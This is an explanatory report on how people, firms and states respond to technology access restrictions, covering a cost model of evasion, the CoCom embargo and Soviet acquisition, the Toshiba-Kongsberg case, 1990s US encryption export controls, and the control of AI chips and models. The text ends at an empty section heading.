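# How people, firms and states respond when access to a technology is restricted

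## What a restricted party can do, and how its choices are measured

An access restriction is a rule or technical block that stops a defined group from obtaining or using a technology that others may have. Governments impose restrictions through export controls and sanctions, and companies impose them by refusing customers, often at login. How much a restriction achieves depends largely on how the people, firms and states it excludes respond. This now matters in practice for artificial intelligence (AI), because governments and developers are trying to limit its risks and spread by controlling who can obtain and use chips and models. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced systems, which makes such control at least possible. But if the excluded parties can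 find a close substitute within a few months, the restriction delays them only by that long.

The cases that follow are the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc, US encryption controls in the 1990s, satellites, blocked websites, Western components in Russia, legal and illegal ways around US limits on AI chips for China, regional bans on AI models, and a June 2026 US order against two models from the developer Anthropic.

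### Four responses

A party that loses access can comply, either by doing without the technology or by applying for permission to have it. It can circumvent the restriction and obtain the technology anyway, for example by smuggling it or by logging in through a server in another country. When a seller lawfully ships goods to one buyer and that buyer passes them on to a forbidden one, this is usually called diversion. A party can also substitute, replacing the technology with one from another source or one it makes itself. Or it can hedge by reducing its dependence on a supplier in case access ends later.

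Unlike the other responses, hedging is open to parties that still have full access, including allies whom nobody has yet threatened. It costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong. *Hosting is not capturing*, a 2026 paper on Hungary's electric-vehicle battery industry, says that a country with several channels for a critical input keeps any one foreign government from controlling its supply, but loses efficiency by maintaining the spare channels.

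In practice, parties mix these responses. A company can smuggle this year's supply while its engineers design a replacement. States can also oppose the restriction itself. *Economic Maneuvering*, a survey of how North Korea, Russia and Iran have handled sanctions, lists diplomatic resistance alongside economic adaptation and evasion. Such resistance aims to change the restriction, whereas the four responses are ways of living under it.

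### Licences, control points and foreign availability

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient. Export controls require the seller of a listed product to hold one. The government restricts access by refusing the licence or attaching conditions to it. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export and can need a licence.

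A restriction works best at a control point, a place in a supply chain or network where one party can cut off or observe others, such as a sole supplier or a login check. Edward Fishman, writing in *Foreign Affairs*, argues that a country needs a near monopoly, not just market leadership, to have such a point. His examples include the American chip designer Nvidia, with more than 85 per cent of the market for AI chips, and China, which refines roughly 90 per cent of the world's rare earths. But market share is an incomplete guide. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) adds the cost of switching, the stocks that buyers already hold and the time it takes to build new capacity. Even when a rival chip is available, its buyer may have to rewrite software and retrain engineers.

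The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that a country's dependence is determined by how well it could substitute if a trade relation ended. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) points out that nearly everyone who followed him, and Hirschman himself in his empirical work, measured observed trade flows instead. Trade flows can be a poor measure of dependence, because a country may buy a great deal from a supplier it could replace next week and very little from one it could not replace in ten years.

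US export law addresses the substitution question through a formal test of foreign availability, applied by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that decides on licences. BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* requires that a product be available in fact to the country concerned, come from a source outside the United States, be of comparable quality, and exist in sufficient quantity to make the control ineffective. Comparable quality covers function, performance, durability and ease of maintenance. For a country on the controlled list, sufficient quantity means enough to meet its military needs. A single foreign prototype would therefore fail the test. If the Secretary of Commerce finds that a product meets all four criteria, the government must normally lift the control or grant the licence. The President can override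 the finding on national security grounds, but must then negotiate with the governments of the supplying countries to make the foreign product unavailable.

### What there is to restrict in AI

Developers train an AI model by running a computation that adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs improve. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable machines can run the model. Training and running a large model both take many specialised processors, chiefly the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia designs for data centres. The United States therefore controls their export in order to slow military and commercial advances by potential adversaries, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026).

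Most customers use a model without receiving its weights. Their software sends requests to the developer's computers and gets answers back through an application programming interface (API). The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download and run without asking permission. Access to a hosted model is much easier to restrict, because the developer can watch how people use it, close an account or withdraw the model altogether. Nobody can recall a downloaded copy, and a skilled user can remove its safeguards.

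A government can thus control chips, weights and use of a running model separately, and Woodward and Rogoyski describe US policy as moving from one to the next. The US restricted chips in October 2022. In January 2025 it issued a rule on weights, which a new administration rescinded before the rule's main obligations took effect. It extended controls to running models in June 2026.

### A simple cost model

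Whether a buyer evades a restriction is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the technology is worth *v* to the buyer. The buyer will circumvent when

*v* > *p* + *F*/*N* + *qL*

Here *p* is the price of the technology and *F* is the fixed cost of setting up an evasion channel (a front company, a bank account, a freight agent who ships goods without checking the buyer). *N* is the number of customers who share the channel, *q* is the chance that the authorities catch the buyer, and *L* is the buyer's loss if they do.

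The formula above takes its structure from the economics of prohibition. *The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006) shows that in a competitive market the price of a banned good equals its ordinary production cost plus what sellers spend on avoiding detection and the losses they expect from confiscation and punishment. The formula above separates out the part of the avoidance cost that stays fixed however many customers there are, and this part favours specialists. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (2026), a model of sanctions evasion on blockchains, finds that small evaders do better to leave evasion to a few operators who spread the fixed cost over everyone's volume.

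The numbers in this example are invented and are in thousands of dollars. A machine is worth 100 to each buyer and sells for 40. A smuggling channel costs 600 to set up. Under light enforcement, the chance of getting caught is 5 per cent and the loss is 200, so the expected loss, *qL*, is 10. Under strict enforcement, the chance is 10 per cent and the loss is 500, so *qL* is 50.

| Customers sharing the channel | Cost per buyer, light enforcement | Cost per buyer, strict enforcement |
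|---|---|---|
| 1 | 650 | 690 |
| 10 | 110 | 150 |
| 20 | 80 | 120 |
| 100 | 56 | 96 |

No buyer would build the channel alone. With 20 customers, it is profitable under light enforcement but shuts down under stricter enforcement, while 100 customers are barely enough to keep it open under the stricter enforcement.

If a domestic substitute costs 4,000 to develop and 50 per machine to make, each machine costs 90 when 100 users share the development cost. Under light enforcement, smuggling costs only 56, so nobody develops the substitute. Under strict enforcement, smuggling costs 96, and the substitute is cheaper. A government that succeeds against smugglers may therefore create customers for a competitor. With 1,000 users, the substitute costs 54 per machine. That is slightly less than smuggling under light enforcement through a channel with 100 customers, but more than the roughly 51 it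 would cost if all 1,000 users shared a channel. If the substitute performs worse than the original, the buyer must also count the lost value as a cost. When the total cost of every option exceeds 100, the buyer complies.

How much to spend on hedging also depends on the probability that the supplier cuts access at all. A buyer who gains 60 from the machine and sees a 10 per cent risk of losing it can sensibly spend up to 6 in advance on a full replacement.

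The model is crude in at least two ways. It treats *q* as independent of *N*, although a channel with many customers is easier to notice, and one raid on it cuts off all of them. It also gives every buyer the same *L*, although a multinational with American customers and bank accounts has far more to lose than a shell company registered for a single shipment. Moreover, deterrence depends on the buyer's own estimate of the risk. Olson (2026), in *How the U.S. Secures Broad Compliance with Little Action*, argues that the US Treasury's sanctions office, which has limited staff, gets more deterrence from each case by penalising large and visible firms. For AI chips, the true value of *q* may be low. Chip controls rely on someone being able to verify where a chip goes after its sale and detect diversion through third countries, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that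 the controls themselves provide neither ability.

### Hubs, and the incentive to leave them

The cost model takes the control point as given. *Weaponised interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), is the best-known account of where control points come from and what states do with them. A payment system or an internet platform is more useful to each user the more other users it has, so newcomers join whatever is already large, and traffic comes to run through a few hubs. Businesses built these hubs for efficiency, and most are in rich countries, above all the United States. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else.

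A state with legal authority over a hub also needs domestic institutions that can give the orders. Farrell and Newman compare SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange international transfers, with the internet. When the United States and its allies agreed, they could read SWIFT's traffic and exclude a country from it. On the internet, the United States could gather vast amounts of information, but at the time it had no institutions for making its internet companies cut off other states. Some markets have no hub, such as oil, which comes from so many sellers that no single point controls it.

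A hosted AI model fits the theory fairly well. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the hub is a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure that serves them. But the provider's power to cut off access weakens its power to monitor use, because a customer who loses access, or leaves for fear of losing it, stops appearing in the provider's logs.

That fear is the basis of the main reply to the theory, which Woodward and Rogoyski summarize as "Coercion invites exit, and repeated coercion accelerates it." Farrell and Newman had already expected targets to isolate themselves or reshape networks in their own favour. They thought the defection of US allies was more dangerous to American power than that of its rivals, because allies hold other important hubs or could credibly build them. They also expected exit to be slow, because states stay in a network as long as leaving would make them worse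 off, and any new alternative is poor without the economies of scale that made the hub attractive.

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) formalise this argument in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. In their model, a dominant state's power over a foreign firm equals the gap between what the firm earns with access and what it could earn without it. Foreign governments therefore subsidise home alternatives, or restrict use of the dominant state's product, to narrow the gap. Each ignores the harm its withdrawal does to the remaining users. In the simplest version of the model, every country withdraws completely, and all end up worse off than they would be with neither coercion nor defences against it. The dominant state can do better by committing in advance to coerce less, because other countries then keep using its product.

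Exit can matter well before it goes that far. Clayton and colleagues find that a state's power rises steeply as its share of an input's supply approaches 100 per cent. If its share falls from 95 per cent to 85, the supply outside its control triples from 5 per cent to 15, which may be enough for a medium-sized country to refuse a demand. The theory doesn't cover how many years exit takes, so evidence on that has to come from the cases.

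### Why visible evasion does not show that a restriction failed

Reports of smuggled goods or of users getting past a block are poor evidence that a restriction does not work, though they are often taken that way. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) starts from the work of the political scientist David Baldwin, who held that economic measures almost never produce full compliance, and that analysts should judge them against the alternatives and against what would have happened otherwise. An access restriction should therefore be judged by comparing what the restricted party has with what it would have had without the restriction.

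A count of smuggled goods misses both the trade that a ban prevented and the domestic production that replaced some of it. Suppose a country would have bought 1,000 machines and, after a ban, smuggles in 200. Journalists can find those 200, but most of the ban's effect is in the 800 that never arrived. If domestic factories supply 500 comparable machines that nobody would otherwise have made, the shortfall is only 300. In a study of Russia's embargo on Western goods, Lukaszuk estimated that smugglers may have moved about $482 million of goods, which is a large sum in isolation but equal to 8.56 per cent of the trade that the embargo had removed.

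A restriction can increase smugglers' revenue even as it reduces the quantity they sell. Becker and colleagues show that when buyers will not easily give a product up, tougher enforcement raises its price by a larger percentage than it reduces sales. If the price rises 10 per cent and users buy 5 per cent less, roughly the response the researchers assume for illegal drugs, sellers take in about 5 per cent more money.

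Both quantities that the test requires are hard to observe. Successful evaders hide, so researchers infer their activity from indirect signs. Scheckenhofer et al. (2025) compared how exports to Russia from friendly and neutral countries changed after the 2022 invasion, using exports to other destinations as a check. Deterred buyers are even harder to count because customs records don't include orders that were never placed. Some firms also refuse permitted trade out of caution, which makes a restriction broader in practice than on paper. One way to handle the problem is to model the extremes. *Escaping Protectionism*, by Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner, places observed enforcement between two hypothetical cases, one with no illicit re-exporting and one in which nothing hinders it.

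The effect of a restriction also depends on when it is measured and for which party. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a developer who withholds a powerful AI model, and calculates how long each kind of user waits for an adequate substitute. Every route to a substitute, such as theft, a middleman or a rival's release, has its own yearly rate of success, and the rates add up. If a spy agency would need two years on average by theft alone and two years by all other means, its average wait is one year, and blocking theft completely would lengthen that to two. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated adversaries wait 1.05 years on average, while the many scattered defenders of computer systems wait 1.43. After two years, about 15 per cent of the adversaries would still lack a substitute, against 25 per cent of the defenders. These figures are assumptions, not measurements, but they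 show how a restriction can hold back the people it is meant to protect for longer than its targets. Casual wrongdoers, who have almost no other route, lose nearly the whole capability for as long as the restriction lasts. Commey also assumes that each party's search succeeds independently of everyone else's. The release of a comparable open-weight model would break that assumption, because it would end the wait on the same day for everyone with the machines to run it.

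## The Western embargo on technology for the Soviet bloc

From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies restricted the sale of advanced technology to the Soviet Union and other communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). CoCom met in Paris, and by the 1980s its members were Japan and most of NATO. The Soviet Union bought what it legally could, stole or smuggled much of the rest, and copied a good deal of what it acquired. Western intelligence later obtained some of the Soviet Union's own records of this effort, which give a rare view of evasion from the evader's side.

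### How CoCom worked

CoCom was not based on a treaty. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, describes it as a gentlemen's agreement whose decisions were recommendations that members had no legal duty to follow. The members kept three common lists, one for nuclear items, one for munitions and one for dual-use goods, meaning civilian products with military uses. A government that wanted to sell a listed product to the East had to ask the others for an exception, and any one of them could block it. But each government could decide for itself on the less sensitive items, which made up about half of the dual-use list.

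Each member relied on its own customs officers and police to enforce the embargo, and CoCom could not punish a government that ignored the rules. Its secretariat had about a dozen people and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year. The main common safeguard was a certificate from the importing country's government that the goods would arrive and that the buyer would not re-export them without permission. Soviet buyers diverted goods through Sweden, Austria and Switzerland, which were outside the system. Only the United States also controlled the re-export of its products from other countries, and several allies regarded this as an infringement of their sovereignty.

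The members also had unequal stakes in trade with the East, which made up 1.7 per cent of US exports, by Wrubel's figures, but 2 to 6 per cent of the trade of the larger European countries. A case from 1976 shows how an American company could lose a sale as a result. The Cyril Bath Company, a toolmaker, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused, then changed its mind because France could supply similar presses, and asked CoCom for an exception. CoCom turned the request down because France had never admitted to selling any. Investigators found that French firms had in fact exported the presses to the Soviet Union without asking CoCom.

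### Organised acquisition

According to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), a Soviet state committee allocated scarce foreign currency for legal purchases of technology and turned to the intelligence services when those purchases failed. The KGB had set up a unit for scientific espionage, Directorate T, in 1970, and its officers abroad were known as Line X. The West learned the unit's scale in 1981, when Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom French intelligence code-named Farewell, handed over about 4,000 documents. According to *The Farewell Dossier*, by Weiss, a former US National Security Council official who read the papers, they named more than 200 Line X officers.

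The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) describes how the Soviet Union collected Western technology. Weapons designers sent requests to the Military Industrial Commission, which ranked them, attached a budget and assigned them to collectors. In one case, collectors obtained a requested American machine for testing memory chips, and engineers copied its design. By the Soviet estimate, this saved several hundred man-years of work. Between 1976 and 1980 the programme fully met more than 3,500 requests and brought in over 30,000 pieces of hardware and 400,000 documents.

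The share of their requests that the Soviets met is uncertain. The Office of the Secretary of Defense says that they met about a third, wholly or partly, in any one year. Weiss puts Line X's success at two-thirds to three-quarters. Both may be right, because Weiss describes one agency over a decade, and a request that failed one year stayed on the list for the next. About 90 per cent of the documents acquired were unclassified, and most of those were under no control. But about 76 per cent of the acquisitions that the Soviets judged most significant had probably been under some form of Western control.

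A second programme bought production equipment in bulk through willing traders. The Office of the Secretary of Defense counted more than 300 participating firms in over 30 countries. Richard Mueller, a West German, was the kind of specialist that the cost model predicts. He at one time ran more than 75 firms in six countries, met his Soviet customers in Moscow, and delivered computers and chip-making equipment worth at least tens of millions of dollars between 1978 and 1983. In late 1983 he bought seven large VAX computers in the United States through front companies in South Africa and West Germany, but Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment on its way east. Soviet buyers could also change routes quickly. Before 1980 they bought hundreds of tons of electronics-grade silicon legally, and after Western governments restricted the sale they kept buying it through diverters.

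Evasion on this scale produced records that Western governments could use against it. Vetrov's papers included a list of what Soviet industry still lacked. NATO governments used the papers to expel or expose about 200 Soviet officers and their sources, and Weiss says that Line X's European operations collapsed. He also says that he proposed feeding the collectors doctored goods, and that the CIA then planted faulty computer chips, gas-pipeline turbines and factory plans. Weiss is not a neutral judge of how well his own idea worked, but his reasoning is still of interest. He expected the scheme to work even if the KGB discovered it, because Soviet engineers would then have had to doubt everything they had stolen.

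### Copying, and what it cost

The best-known Soviet copies were the Ryad mainframe computers, which reproduced the architecture of IBM's 360 and 370 series. Soviet chipmakers also copied smaller parts. Their KR580IK80A microprocessor was a modified version of Intel's 8080A, and they carried the American part number over into their own. The Office of the Secretary of Defense traced most Soviet integrated circuits to a Western original.

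The Soviets estimated that documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter saved them about five years of development and research worth some $55 million. Copying a proven design also spared engineers the dead ends that the original designers had run into.

Copying arguably tied Soviet industry to designs that were already ageing. A copier can't start until the original exists, and then needs time to obtain it, take it apart and build a factory for it. Better espionage shortens that delay but doesn't remove it. Each copy also created a need for the next one. In the mid-1970s the radio industry ministry asked for technical documents, dated 1974 or later, on IBM's 370 computers and their operating system, and for news of IBM's future projects. The Office of the Secretary of Defense concluded that the Soviets had become adequate in nearly all important military technologies but depended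 on the West for innovation and had to follow the direction Western designers took.

The Office also expected copying to get harder. To reproduce an advanced chip, engineers had to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, work out how they fitted together and then master the manufacturing steps, which they couldn't learn from the chip. It therefore predicted in 1985 that the gap in microelectronics would widen again.

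The Soviet Union copied Western designs partly by choice, not only because of the embargo. Soviet planners compared every major project with the best Western equivalent before approving it, and managers took less risk with a design that already worked abroad than with an untried domestic one.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In the mid-1970s Soviet officials asked Toshiba Machine, a Japanese toolmaker, for advanced milling machines. The company refused, then saw a French rival, Ratier-Forest, apparently fill the order. When the officials hinted at a new purchase in 1979 and 1980, Toshiba Machine's president told his export manager to "do what had to be done to get the business". These details come from Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*, which summarises an inquiry that the parent company, Toshiba Corporation, commissioned from a New York law firm.

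The Soviets wanted the machines because, according to Wrubel, an American spy ring led by John Walker had warned them that the US Navy was tracking their submarines by propeller noise. A Soviet trade organisation, Tekmashimport, approached a small Japanese trading firm with a Moscow office, Wako Koeki, which brought in Toshiba Machine. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, agreed to supply the computers that would guide the machines. The parties signed five contracts in 1981, and Toshiba Machine made a second sale without Kongsberg two years later.

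| | First sale | Second sale |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | 1981 | 1983 |
| Machines | Four with nine axes, for propellers up to 30 feet across | Four with five axes |
| Price | $17.4 million | $10.7 million |
| Description given to Japanese officials | Two-axis boring machines for an electric utility | Drilling machines |
| In use in Leningrad | First two by December 1983, the rest later | By late 1984 |

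An axis is a direction in which a machine can move its tool or the workpiece. A machine that controls many axes at once can cut the continuous curve of a propeller blade, but CoCom allowed no more than two. Toshiba Machine therefore gave its MBP-110 a new model number, and Kongsberg told Norwegian officials that its controllers were for simpler equipment. The Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold* reports that the first four machines left Japan in downgraded form and that Kongsberg staff restored them in Leningrad. When Soviet visitors came to the Japanese factory, engineers demonstrated only the simple functions during working hours and the rest after everyone else had gone home.

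The scheme came to light slowly. Japanese officials say that Wako Koeki's Moscow manager, Kazuo Kumagai, demanded money for his silence in December 1985 and wrote to CoCom when nobody paid. Pentagon officials say they pieced it together from several clues. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), by a CIA analyst, describes what followed. The United States first raised the matter with Japan in 1986. Japan denied the allegation, and that December it rejected fuller evidence, relying on what Toshiba had told it. Norway began a serious investigation in early 1987. Meanwhile, Toshiba Machine employees were burning records in the factory furnaces. Japan acknowledged the violations only after press reports and a police raid, more than a year after the first American complaint.

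#### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quieter?

A Pentagon source cited a secret assessment that the Soviets had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion over 15 to 20 years to compensate. Other estimates of the damage ran from $1 billion to $100 billion, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), a range so wide that it suggests nobody had measured the damage.

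Timing is the main difficulty for the claim. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale*, the Japanese defence critic Hideo Aoki says that Soviet submarines had been growing quieter since about 1980. The American naval analyst Norman Polmar thought it "highly unlikely" that the machines had affected the newest classes, Sierra and Akula, because the Soviets had launched both by mid-1984. Kumagai, who had interpreted for the installers, said the first machines were not fully tested until that autumn. He added that two of them stood in a shipyard that built only surface vessels. Wrubel reports that US officials later decided the five-axis machines were the ones used for submarines. Those machines arrived second, which makes the timing even harder to reconcile with the claim. Polmar credited much of the improvement to better engine mountings and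 quieter cooling pumps, though he expected the machines to help the Soviets in the long run.

Toshiba's staff also reported that when they arrived in Leningrad, they saw a French machine cutting a sharply twisted propeller. In the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*, a US government source replied that the submarines had gone quiet only after the Japanese machines were installed. Norwegian police then found a much wider trade. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reported that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years. These sales make CoCom's failure in machine tools look larger and the effect of Toshiba's eight machines look smaller. The CIA analyst adds that many in the Defense Department leaked intelligence on the case while arguing for more money for submarines.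 Some later opinion still sides with the Pentagon. A review in the Naval Submarine League's *Innovation in the U.S. Navy's Silent Cold War Struggle with Soviet Submarine* says that *The Third Battle*, Cote's history of the US effort to track Soviet submarines, treats the Toshiba sale as a major blow, although the book dates the period of equal quietness from 1980.

#### The penalties

A Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $15,700, and gave two executives suspended sentences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. It convicted them only over parts and software, because the time limit for prosecuting the machine sales had run out. The trade ministry imposed a heavier penalty, barring the company from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million. If Toshiba Machine had foreseen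 that ban, its $28 million of sales would have been worth the risk only if it put the chance of discovery below about 28 per cent. It may well have thought the chance was that low, having seen a competitor apparently take the same business unpunished.

The parent company, Toshiba, had much more to lose, with American sales of about $2.3 billion a year. Its chairman and president resigned, and the US Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban most Toshiba imports. The trade law that Congress passed in August 1988 included sanctions against the firms. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. Japan raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to five and promised to double its export inspectors to about 80. Wrubel says the United States had previously overlooked its allies' evasions for fear of breaking up CoCom.

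### How far behind the Soviet Union was, and why

Weiss puts the Soviet Union more than a decade behind the West in computers and microelectronics in the early 1970s. The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that the gap in microelectronics shrank from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in 1985. It attributed most of this to Western production equipment, of which the Soviets had acquired more than 2,500 major pieces. But Roald Sagdeev, who had been Mikhail Gorbachev's science adviser, wrote in 1994 that the country had trailed by 15 years in both fields.

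These figures point to different causes of the gap. If illicit equipment halved it in a decade, lack of access had been holding Soviet industry back, and tighter enforcement would have mattered a great deal. If the gap was still 15 years wide despite all that buying, the main problem was what happened to the equipment after it arrived. The Pentagon's estimate came from a department that wanted stricter controls, and a large Soviet gain helped its case. Sagdeev was looking back over computing as a whole, and the gap may have widened again after 1985, as the Pentagon had predicted.

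Plenty of evidence supports the second explanation. Even the Office of the Secretary of Defense attributed the Soviets' continuing dependence to weak incentives, rigid bureaucracy, secrecy and isolation. It found them strong in basic research but poor at getting a device into mass production. *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, by Galeev and Sastry, uses Soviet archives to show that agencies bid against each other for the same goods. A truck factory, military plants, the state tourist company and the Olympic Committee all tried to get the same IBM computer.

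The embargo's effect is clearest for supercomputers. In 1974 President Nixon prohibited exports of the most powerful machines, and Weiss says that Line X never obtained designs for one and that Soviet scientists could not build one themselves. The embargo and the Soviet Union's difficulty in turning research into products worked together here, since a country better at developing products might have replaced what it could not buy. No one has convincingly established how much each contributed. CoCom began before the computer industry had really formed, so there is no earlier period of open trade for comparison.

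### Two verdicts on CoCom

Galeev and Sastry, who compare CoCom with today's controls on chips for China, conclude that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", despite poor enforcement. In support of this view, Soviet collectors failed to meet most of their requests in any given year, spent heavily on those they did meet, and never closed the gap in computing. The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* (1987) also calls controls an appropriate response to Soviet acquisition, provided that the allies applied them together. Supporters of tighter rules pointed to the cost of leaks. The Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* cites a Pentagon estimate that Soviet acquisitions cost Western defence budgets $20 billion to $50 billion a year. That estimate covers only the technology that got through, so it doesn't measure how much the embargo stopped.

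The opposing view is that the controls mainly took business away from Western exporters, especially American ones. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* argues that refusing a licence merely gave the sale to another seller, without keeping the product out of circulation. The strongest figures for this view come from a study by the economic consultant William Finan for the same National Academies panel. He put the direct cost to the US economy in 1985 at $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs, and the total cost at $17.1 billion including lost spending elsewhere, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*.

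However, Finan estimated the cost of American national security controls, which went well beyond CoCom's. Of the 214 categories on the US control list, only 124 matched CoCom's. For the other 90, a European or Japanese competitor could often sell what an American firm could not, so the exporter bore the cost while the Soviet buyer lost little. His estimate is therefore a better argument against the United States acting alone than against CoCom. The panel accepted both the high cost and the need for joint controls. On its European trip, it repeatedly heard that firms in allied countries, which could still buy the American products under US control, were switching to non-American suppliers for those items, partly because of the added cost.

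## US controls on exporting encryption in the 1990s

CoCom dealt mainly with machines, which customs officers had some chance of finding in a shipment. Encryption software was much harder to stop at a border, because anyone with one copy could make more at almost no cost and send them abroad over a telephone line. The United States restricted its export anyway, and people often cite the episode in arguments about AI models. Programmers responded by publishing their code and suing the government, while companies weakened their products or had the strong versions written abroad.

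### Key length

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, each either 0 or 1, so every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible 40-bit keys and 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible 128-bit keys. If the scrambling method has no weaknesses, an attacker has to try the keys one by one.

By the mid-1990s it was already practical to break 40-bit encryption by trying every possible key. According to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), part of a study that Congress had ordered, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke a 40-bit key in eight days with one $83,000 computer. The machine tested about 830,000 keys a second, so it could have tried every 40-bit key in 15 days. At that speed, trying every 56-bit key would take about 2,750 years, and every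 128-bit key about 10²⁵ years. A thousand such machines could try every 56-bit key in less than three years, but would still need about 10²² years for the 128-bit keys.

### Why the government treated encryption as a munition

In the mid-twentieth century, strong encryption was almost entirely a government and military technology. The United States put it on the Munitions List, alongside weapons, because its spread would make foreign communications harder to read. The State Department issued export licences but relied almost entirely on the judgement of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and deciphers those communications. The lawyers Altman and McGlone point out in *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls* that Americans could buy and use any encryption they liked at home. Export licensing was therefore the only effective way for the NSA to limit what reached other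 countries.

Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council's committee that they expected encryption to erode their ability to gather intelligence in the long run. The committee concluded that the controls were meant to delay encryption's spread. The controls also gave the government information, since companies had to explain their products in detail to get a licence.

In 1992 the government agreed to treat mass-market software more leniently if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. The committee could find no analytical basis for that limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. Banks could get much stronger products, and in practice so could the foreign branches of American firms. For everyone else, the Munitions List let the State Department decide on a licence without considering whether comparable products were available abroad, which the Commerce Department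 had to consider in its own licensing decisions.

### Code on the internet, in print and in court

Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. He told people not to use it outside the United States, but someone else posted it to an internet discussion group and it soon spread around the world. US Customs began a criminal investigation in 1993. The Justice Department closed the case in January 1996 without charging Zimmermann or giving a reason, and by then nobody could have recalled the copies.

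Few people used PGP, even though it was free for foreign users and carried almost no legal risk for them. The cost model would predict that nearly everyone who valued encryption would use it. For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven people who had taken part in the policy debates of the time, and several recalled that PGP was too difficult for anyone but an expert. Stewart Baker, then the NSA's chief lawyer, said the agency worried far more about large companies than small developers, because it expected small developers to make mistakes it could exploit. The National Research Council took a similar view of the Zimmermann case, reasoning that two copies of a good program abroad were harmless but that 20 million might not be.

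Encryption code could legally leave the country in printed books. Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* contained working source code and came with a disk of the same code. In 1994 Phil Karn, a programmer, asked permission to export both. The State Department allowed the book, which had already sold more than 1,500 copies overseas, but refused the disk. Cryptographers ridiculed the decision because anyone could type in the code from the book. The National Research Council's committee saw some logic in it, because typing takes effort and introduces errors, and because allowing the disk would have made it hard to refuse similar software. Karn sued, and a judge dismissed his case in March 1996 as a political question.

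Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, noticed that the government allowed the export of hash functions, which check that nobody has altered a file but don't hide its contents. He wrote a short program, Snuffle, that turned a hash function into an encryption tool. After failing for several years to get permission to publish it, he sued in February 1995. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and later that the licensing rules unconstitutionally restrained it. In November 1996 President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein had to challenge a new set of rules. Patel rejected those as well, but the government got her order suspended while it appealed. An appeals court ruled for Bernstein in May 1999.

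Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to teach a simple encryption program to a class that often included foreign students, which could count as an export. He sued in August 1996 after officials gave him no clear answer, and he too had to redirect his case at the Commerce Department's rules. In April 2000 an appeals court held in his case as well that source code had First Amendment protection, but by then the government had relaxed the controls.

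### Companies at home and abroad

American information technology companies made about half their sales abroad, so they had more at stake than the programmers did. They had several legal ways around the controls. A company could write a program without encryption and sell the source code to a foreign firm, which would add encryption and resell the product. It could also work with independent partners who used knowledge already available worldwide. In early 1996 RSA Data Security, the American firm behind the two algorithms that the 40-bit exemption covered, announced that it would fund Chinese government scientists to write new encryption software. Officials tried to close some of these routes by requiring licences even for programs that contained no encryption but had a "socket" where a user could plug it in.

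*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found that some American companies, including RSA, Sun and the company that now sold PGP, had bought foreign expertise and kept it abroad, which let them ship strong encryption products from countries with looser rules.

Foreign companies used the controls in their advertising. Cybernetica, in Estonia, promised long keys, no back doors and no "political" restrictions on key length. JCP, a British firm, called the exportable American tools "crippled". Baltimore Technologies, based in London, sold a program that sent a browser's traffic through its own 128-bit encryption, so customers could keep their American browser and replace only its weak encryption.

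The German company Brokat started by offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. A committee advising the US government reported in 1998 that Brokat, founded only four years earlier, had half of the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue. Restricting one small component had helped a foreign competitor enter a much larger business, although Brokat presumably had other strengths too.

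### Counting foreign products

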